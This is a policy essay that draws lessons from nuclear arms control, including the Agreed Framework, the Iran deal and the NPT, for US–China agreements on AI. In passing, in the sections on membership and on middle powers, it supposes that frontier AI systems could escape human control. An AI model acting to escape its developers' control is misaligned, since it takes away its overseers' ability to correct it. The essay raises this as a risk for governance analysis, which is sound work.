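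The related Nunn–Lugar programme shows that destroying weapons can have a lasting effect even if cooperation ends, while joint work to guard them can stop. From 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. By May 2013 the programme had helped to deactivate 7,616 warheads and destroy 926 long-range missiles, according to the *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) from DTRA, the Pentagon agency in charge. Russia refused to renew the agreement in 2012, and in December 2014, after annexing Crimea, it ended most of the remaining joint work on protecting its nuclear material, according to Roll Call's *Russia Ends U.S. Nuclear Security Treaty, Blames Politics* (2015). The missiles stayed destroyed, but nuclear stores need guarding indefinitely, and the Americans could no longer help with that or see how well Russia was doing it.

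### A freeze that North Korea could undo

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea shut down its one working plutonium reactor and stopped building two much larger ones. An international consortium promised to build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and to supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until they were ready.

The freeze prevented a great deal of plutonium production. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the small reactor could have produced about 6 kilograms a year and the two unfinished ones together about 276. A former US ambassador to South Korea thought that without the freeze North Korea could have had as many as 100 nuclear weapons by 2003, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*.

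However, North Korea kept its plutonium plant on standby and stored used fuel containing another 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. It also secretly bought equipment to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The United States and its partners were slow to deliver. They had aimed to finish the first reactor in 2003, but workers did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. American officials had to find money for the oil every year as its cost rose from about $30 million to more than $100 million (Congressional Research Service, 2002).

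In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment. John Bolton, a senior State Department official who opposed the Agreed Framework, later called the intelligence "the hammer I had been looking for". The consortium stopped the oil in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and announced in January that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It then extracted the stored plutonium and, Hecker thinks, probably built a bomb in less than a year. By his rough estimate it had enough material for about 45 bombs by 2020.

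Hecker argues that the United States gave up a working freeze on plutonium to punish an enrichment programme that was still at an early stage. A government that ignores cheating may invite more of it, so some response was reasonable. But the United States could have made further oil shipments depend on an end to enrichment, and kept the plutonium freeze while it negotiated.

President George W. Bush's administration reviewed the uranium purchase in the same period and reached the opposite decision, approving new price terms in June 2002 to last until 2013. North Korea's cheating explains much of the difference, but so does money. Ending the uranium purchase would have deprived American utilities of nearly half their fuel, while ending the oil shipments spared Congress a growing expense.

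### Cyber theft and the threat of sanctions

In September 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to help its companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary spying. The Obama administration held back sanctions it had been preparing against Chinese companies. The two sides agreed to regular talks and a hotline but no inspections, so American intelligence agencies and security companies had to judge compliance from the intrusions they could see.

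The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that intrusions by 72 groups it linked to China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the deal was announced. FireEye suggested other causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces and the American decision in May 2014 to charge five Chinese officers with hacking. Hackers may also have become harder to detect as the work moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service. The threat of sanctions probably contributed to the decline, and the agreement may have reinforced it.

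It is also uncertain how long the improvement lasted. Security companies reported new Chinese attempts to break into American firms within weeks of the announcement. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and the United States had justified its tariffs partly by accusing China of stealing technology. China could easily rebuild anything it had dismantled, so it could resume the theft whenever it thought the benefits were worth the risk.

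### Compliance did not save the Iran deal

Iran accepted much closer checks in 2015. It removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. It also agreed not to enrich uranium above 3.67 percent. These steps lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits.

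President Donald Trump withdrew in May 2018 anyway. He objected that some limits would expire after ten or fifteen years and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or the armed groups it supported. Iran waited a year before exceeding the limits. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, fairly close to the 90 percent that a bomb requires, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Although Iran had shipped uranium to Russia, it had kept enough machines and expertise to make more.

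The deal was very vulnerable to a change of president. Obama had not submitted it to the Senate as a treaty, and in 2015 forty-seven Republican senators warned Iran that his successor could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". It also had few American beneficiaries. The United States had kept most of its own trade embargo, and Boeing, which had agreed to sell Iran 80 aircraft, had not delivered any.

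Trump tried to negotiate a replacement in 2025. Israel attacked Iran two days before the sixth round of talks, and nine days later the United States bombed three nuclear sites, as the Carnegie Endowment's *The United States and Iran Must Overcome Four Challenges for Nuclear Talks* (2025) recounts. A second war began in February 2026. In June the two governments signed a memorandum that offered sanctions waivers and called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision. Within about a week they were contradicting each other about whether inspectors could visit the bombed sites, according to The Yeshiva World's *UN Nuclear Agency Boss Says Inspectors Will Visit Iran's Nuclear Sites*.

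Iran and the United States also read a clause on the Strait of Hormuz differently. Iran thought it could manage shipping there and perhaps charge tolls after 60 days, while the United States insisted on free passage. WTOP News' *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) says this clause seems to have caused the deal to collapse. The memorandum lasted less than a month and left the detailed nuclear terms to a final agreement that the two sides never reached.

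By November the IAEA could not verify where the 440 kilograms were. Iran says it need not accept full monitoring while under threat of attack, and accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is therefore especially strong here. Iran had already seen the United States leave the deal despite Iran's good inspection record.

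### When bargaining power is about to shift

Some deals fail even when both governments are honest and agree on the facts. The political scientist James Fearon explained one reason, the commitment problem, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). If one side will be stronger later, it can't credibly promise not to demand better terms then.

Suppose A and B can share benefits worth 10 a year for ten years, or 100 in all. A is ahead now. If it breaks with B at once, A gets 55, B gets 25, and the conflict destroys the remaining 20. Both would prefer a deal that gave A 60 and B 40. But A will lose its lead after a year, and from then on B will need to offer it only 35 of the remaining 90. Even if B gives A all 10 from the first year, A expects only 45 in total. So A breaks with B now, although both would have done better under the 60/40 deal.

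B can't give A enough before the balance shifts. If the shift were slower and A expected 50 of the remaining 90, B could persuade A to wait by giving it half of the first year's benefits.

The uranium purchase largely avoided this problem because selling surplus material hardly changed the balance between Russia and the United States. North Korea's position was more dangerous, because if it had dismantled its reactors first, it would have had little to bargain with when the Americans fell behind schedule. The Agreed Framework was meant to solve this by pairing the two sides' steps. North Korea would send its used fuel abroad as the main parts of the first new reactor arrived, and would finish dismantling its old reactors before the second was complete. This plan was sensible, but the first of those exchanges was so many years away that it never happened. Smaller and earlier exchanges, like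 the uranium shipments, would have tested each side's intentions.

Irreversible steps are therefore valuable to the buyer, but they are risky for the government that takes them. A government is more likely to agree to them if it has a surplus of what it is giving up, as Russia did, or if it gets something equally hard to take back.

AI makes both conditions harder to meet. A lead might grow or disappear within months, and a country that gave it up could lose more than later payments would be worth. AI also has few good equivalents to diluted uranium. A company that deletes a model can secretly keep a copy, and its researchers will still know how they built it. Governments could destroy chips in front of inspectors, but factories would keep making more.

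Even a deal that collapses may reduce the danger if people use the time well. A few more years of safety research would still be useful after a pause ended, unlike an unfinished reactor in North Korea. But if both countries kept accumulating chips during the pause, as in Gan's model, either could advance very quickly afterwards, much as North Korea did with its stored plutonium.

### What the AI deals limit

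None of the AI deals of 2025 and 2026 limits how capable a model either country may train, how quickly it may train one or how much computing power it may use. Most of the terms concern only goods or money, such as chips, minerals, investment and tariff cuts.

The security conditions on the Gulf sales are a partial exception. They may make it harder for thieves or unauthorised users to access advanced chips, which would reduce some risks. But the same agreements supply far more computing power and don't require the buyers to test the models they train with it.

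Most of the terms that do concern AI risk are about sharing information. The dialogue between the United States and China could spread better testing methods, and the incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Only the understanding about military AI restricts either government. It is unwritten, and it covers the use of models but not their development.

The trade terms have features that helped earlier deals last, but here they protect trade rather than safety. American chip companies profit from exports and farmers from Chinese purchases, so both have reasons to defend the deals. Utilities that bought Russian fuel had a similar interest, but every shipment they bought also removed bomb material. Chip sales to China or the Gulf instead add to the supply of computing power, and no safety measure depends on those sales continuing.

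Most of the concessions are also easy to reverse. In October 2025, the United States and China each suspended export restrictions for a year, and Trump said that they would renegotiate annually. The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025) noted that several of their informal deals had already failed that year because the two sides disagreed about the terms. Yearly renewal limits how much each side risks, as instalments do. But each Russian uranium delivery left the United States with something of value even if no more followed, whereas a country may be left with very little once the other side restores a suspended export control.

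### The chip rule before Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule on chips and remote computing. The rule tested whether the two governments could keep safety talks separate from their rivalry. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China supplied critical minerals. China's foreign ministry said the new rule went against the consensus between the two countries.

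The rule might restrain Chinese AI more than anything the two governments have agreed on. Before the rule was released, the Institute for Progress forecast that overseas data centres would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. Strict enforcement could cut off much of this. But a unilateral rule does not make Chinese companies test their models more carefully, and it leaves American companies free to advance as fast as before.

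Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said after the summit that competition would not affect the understanding on military AI, The Straits Times reported. The early evidence supports him, since China still promised more cooperation on AI after the new chip rule. But the two subjects overlapped in Washington. Bessent had discussed the incident channel with China in September, and his department helped draft the chip rule, according to NDTV.

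Xi also had reasons to keep talking. In the article NDTV carried, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said that Chinese officials blamed the restrictions on divisions within the US administration, which gave them a reason to preserve their relationship with Trump. The timing was not a complete surprise either. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* observed that Trump often takes or threatens action on technology before such meetings. The talks may have continued because Xi wanted something from Trump on chips, in which case safety and rivalry were still closely connected.

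A limit on training would be harder to separate from the rivalry between the United States and China than a promise to keep humans in command. Both countries can keep that promise without changing which of them is ahead, but a training limit would directly affect the lead that the United States is using export controls to protect. If China accepted such a limit and the United States then cut China's supply of chips again, Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether the limit was for safety or containment.

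The safety talks also depend heavily on the two presidents. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". In mid-November the incident channel was not yet operating, and the two governments relied mainly on direct contacts between senior officials, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to China as Trump Meets Xi*. If nothing changes before Trump's term ends in January 2029, his successor would inherit a dialogue, an unfinished channel and an unwritten understanding.

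## Can an agreement between two powers bind everyone else?

Even if the United States and China agreed to limit AI and kept their word, more than 190 other governments would not be bound by the agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Two decades after a far more ambitious plan failed, they drafted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, which now covers nearly every country.

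### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 an American government committee, advised by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should run every dangerous part of the nuclear industry. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, with punishments that no country could veto. Five days later the Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko proposed a rival plan. The commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals that December by ten votes, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

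Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the Baruch Plan. It began with a survey of Soviet nuclear resources, and the United States could have taken the results and then abandoned the plan. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium and thorium, and that the plan required it to give up both at once. Many American officials also expected to keep their monopoly for years, so they saw little urgency. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

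The Baruch Plan would have required both rivals to give up the bomb. The NPT let them keep it and mainly restrained everyone else.

### A text written by two

By the mid-1960s both superpowers were worried about who would get the bomb next, especially after China tested one in October 1964. The Soviet Union feared a West German bomb most. The United States had been promoting a shared NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany some say over nuclear weapons, and serious talks on a non-proliferation treaty had to wait until Washington dropped the idea. The Soviet Union put up with the American weapons stationed in allied countries. It still thought they violated the spirit of the treaty but muted its criticism, according to PIR Center's *Negotiations on Articles I II of the NPT* (2025).

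The two governments co-chaired the disarmament committee in Geneva and negotiated the draft in private. The National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) notes that their agreed text of August 1967 had no wording on inspections or article on disarmament. They added both over the following months, in talks with allies and with non-aligned countries such as Mexico. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and more than 50 other countries signed the treaty on 1 July 1968.

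The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which covers the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others make them. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check that they do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament. Any member can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

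Italian officials resented what they called "second-class status" under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India refused to sign because it had a nuclear-armed China on its border, and Pakistan refused because India did. Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil did. France and China did not join until 1992.

### Why so few countries built the bomb

In the mid-1960s American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to build nuclear weapons. By the National Security Archive's count, only five more have built them since the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature (Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea), and South Africa later dismantled its bombs. The comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, since a country with an incentive to build a bomb may still decide against it. But more than 30 states have explored building one at some point,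 so something stopped most of them.

The norm probably helped by reassuring countries about their neighbours. In 1963 the Swedish prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could build a bomb fairly quickly but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. He hoped an agreement among the great powers would spare his government the choice. His reasoning resembles that in a stag hunt. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats Sweden as a country for which the treaty's own terms were enough. Bell and colleagues (2023) instead list it among the countries that the United States persuaded or coerced.

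Verdier's main argument is that the superpowers combined the treaty with private deals because this let them give away less than using either alone. Suppose restraint by each of 63 countries is worth 6 to the superpowers. Fifty countries would give up the bomb in return for benefits worth 1, ten would need 4, and three would need 10. Giving the first sixty countries the same benefits would take 4 each, or 240 in total. A treaty offering 1 to each of the sixty, plus private deals worth another 3 to each of the ten, would take 90 (60 + 30). The last three would need more than their restraint is worth, so the superpowers leave them out and penalise them.

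Alliances provided many of the private benefits. Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it was in NATO, whereas Sweden, outside the alliance, kept a weapons programme until 1972.

South Korea needed threats as well. It ratified the NPT in 1975, while President Park Chung-hee was pursuing a bomb. A secret report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger said Park had told his scientists to build nuclear weapons by 1977, according to the National Security Archive (2017). South Korea was also trying to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. The United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor South Korea was building, and promised to keep its troops in the country. Canada and France cooperated with the United States, according to History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*. Park ended the talks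 with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*. The United States put similar pressure on Taiwan around the same time.

Pressure seems to work best before a nuclear weapons programme starts. *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) finds that American sanctions have deterred countries from starting programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible, but have not stopped existing ones. The deterrent effect is easy to miss because deterred countries never appear in lists of sanctions cases.

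### Suppliers and inspectors

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, exposed a gap in the system. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water for it. Kissinger admitted that American safeguards had been "lousy", according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. Officials offered him a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced suppliers, and he chose the discreet meeting. Seven suppliers met in London in 1975, as Reitmann (2025) recounts in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*. They included the United States and the Soviet Union.

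The Nuclear Suppliers Group published its export rules in 1978. A country that wants to buy a reactor or enrichment equipment from a member must now accept inspections of all its nuclear activities, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. In 1992 the group added goods with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers and machine tools, after learning how close Iraq had come to a bomb. The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe argues that suppliers naturally compete for customers, and that the rules worked by limiting this competition, which had helped India and looked likely to help others.

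Iraq was an NPT member with regular inspections, but the inspectors mostly saw what it had declared. They did better in North Korea. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* argues that the treaty worked there by exposing the violation, even though it could not stop North Korea from leaving. A State Department analyst had warned in 1968 that a country could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" as a member, then withdraw and quickly build weapons. Iran may be the next test. It is still a member, but on 12 November 2026 the clerical body that chooses its supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the treaty, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran* (2026).

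No single explanation covers all these cases. Coe and Vaynman (2015) combine the explanations most convincingly in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. They argue that nuclear weapons would have spread widely unless the superpowers had worked together to coerce some states, but that the superpowers could manage this only because most states complied voluntarily. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti objects that this account neglects the wider Cold War, especially Soviet fear of a West German bomb. The superpowers could also put other priorities ahead of nonproliferation. President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained that the United States still objected to Pakistan's programme but would now set this objection aside "for the time being".

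If cooperation between the superpowers held the system together, rivalry should weaken it, and there are signs that it has. Russia and China once supported sanctions on Iran and North Korea but now obstruct them, according to the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*. In May 2026, the treaty's members failed to agree on a final document for the third review conference in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the five nuclear powers still worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft.

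### How many states would have to join an AI agreement

Some AI dangers depend on the least careful developer. Suppose ten countries have models good enough to help terrorists design a pathogen. In nine of them, the chance that this leads to a disaster is 0.5 percent a year, and in the tenth it is 15 percent. The overall risk is about 19 percent a year. If the United States and China are among the nine and eliminate their own risk, the overall risk only falls to about 18 percent. If the tenth country instead becomes as careful as the others, it falls to about 5 percent. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. An agreement between two careful powers does little to reduce the overall risk unless they can also change the careless country's behaviour.

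Other dangers depend on the most advanced developer. For example, only a country at the frontier can lose control of a system more capable than any before it. If nobody except the United States and China could build such a system in the next three years, an agreement between them would remove most of that danger for that period, whatever France or India did. The agreement must include every state that could build such a system before the agreement expires, so a longer agreement needs more members.

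A danger that begins at the frontier can also turn into a weakest-link problem as training takes less computing power. Suppose the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today would take a tenth as many after a little over three years, and about a thousandth after ten. A fixed threshold based on training calculations would therefore let through more dangerous models every year. South Korean and Chinese rules already single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ calculations, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article published by GCSP, a Swiss foundation. The article also reports a proposal to use 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ as an international threshold and to review it as algorithms improve.

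The NPT has survived with four nuclear-armed states outside it, partly because those states can usually be deterred from using their weapons. An AI agreement with four countries outside it might fail if any of them could release a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen, since terrorists are much harder to deter.

### Chips, open weights and rival suppliers

For now, the United States and China are well placed to control the frontier. The UN panel estimates that all other countries together have about 10 percent of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers. Advanced chips also come from a short supply chain. Verdier notes that the United States and the Soviet Union had a near-monopoly on nuclear fuel until 1977, which let them demand full inspections even from countries that had not signed the treaty. The United States could attach similar conditions to chips.

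But the superpowers controlled nuclear supplies together, whereas the United States uses its control of chips against China. If the United States refused chips to a third country that rejected a safety rule, China could offer its own, though it currently has few to spare.

Openly released models are a bigger problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them and the developer can't take them back. Users can also train away many of the safeguards. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so controls on large clusters would not stop a small country or a well-funded group from using it. Chinese models, many of them open, trail American ones by about seven months on average. A dangerous ability that first appeared in a closed American model might therefore be free to download within a year or so, unless Chinese developers chose to hold it back.

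In the NPT, the nuclear powers promised not to transfer weapons "to any recipient whatsoever". The closest AI equivalent is a protocol that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described in May 2026, under which Washington and Beijing would keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors. To keep such a promise, both governments would have to stop their companies from publishing the weights of the most dangerous models.

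China has reasons not to join a rule against publishing dangerous model weights. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told Axios that China was repeating its "Huawei strategy" with open models, offering them abroad for little or nothing, often with the infrastructure to run them. The United States is also trying to get other countries to build on its technology, through programs such as Pax Silica. This competition for customers looks more like the nuclear market before 1975 than after it. A joint rule would require both countries to give up customers and influence, and each would worry that the other was still secretly supplying those customers.

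Zaidi and Dafoe point out other differences from nuclear technology: private companies lead AI development, AI is worth far more to the economy than nuclear energy was in the 1940s, and newcomers can enter the field more easily. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack also gains fairly little from more warheads, whereas AI has no obvious point beyond which more progress stops being useful. Outsiders therefore have more reason to keep developing AI than Sweden had to keep pursuing nuclear weapons.

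A narrower rule might spread more easily. GCSP argues that governments are independently adopting similar requirements, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release and reporting serious incidents quickly. New York gives companies about 72 hours to report a serious incident. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release. If the United States and China required the same tests, a company elsewhere would have to pass them to sell in either market. This would not affect military systems or models that people download for free.

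### What the middle powers want

Countries that can't lead in AI still have things the leaders need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, Taiwan and South Korea make the chips, the United Arab Emirates has money and energy for data centres, and the European Union and India have large markets. Any of them could weaken a deal between the two powers by withholding cooperation. A country could also host a laboratory that wanted to escape limits at home, though the country would need enough chips to make the move worthwhile.

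India and many other countries in the Global South judge AI governance mainly by who gets access to frontier models and on what terms, according to GCSP. This is understandable, because they would lose out now by going without AI, while other countries are building the systems that might escape control. Some richer countries worry about access too. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that his country wants "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, has called the push for home-grown AI infrastructure "backward and counterproductive".

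The NPT's offer of civilian technology suggests a possible exchange, in which the leading powers would guarantee other countries the use of their best models over the internet but keep the weights secret. Users would get most of the benefit, and the developer could still block dangerous requests. But the supplier could also cut off a whole country, and Washington's decision in June to put export controls on Anthropic's newest models showed how suddenly access can change. A guarantee from both powers would be worth more, because a country cut off by one could turn to the other.

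Many governments also object to the idea that two states should write the rules. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turbov, 2026) argues that the focus on Washington and Beijing hides a good deal of cooperation elsewhere. Turbov and his colleagues analysed 1,041 policy documents from bodies including the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN and the G20, and found that these bodies were arriving at similar priorities by different methods. The African Union has insisted since 2022 that Africans should develop their own rules for AI, and ASEAN gains influence by hosting talks with the United States, China and India on its own terms. But the shared priorities he lists are mostly matters such as accountability, data protection and jobs. Agreement on these could make later cooperation easier, but it doesn't restrict the development of the most advanced AI systems.

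The NPT's history supports both sides of this dispute. Two governments could agree on a first draft in private more easily than eighteen could in committee, but most others joined only after they had helped to change it. They accepted a disarmament promise with no numbers or dates, and in 2026 they were still seeking specific commitments. Governments that remember this will probably want the United States and China to accept inspections and measurable limits first. Such an agreement could be easier to defend than the NPT, because it would demand most from the countries with the most advanced AI. So far the two powers have made no such agreement for others to join.
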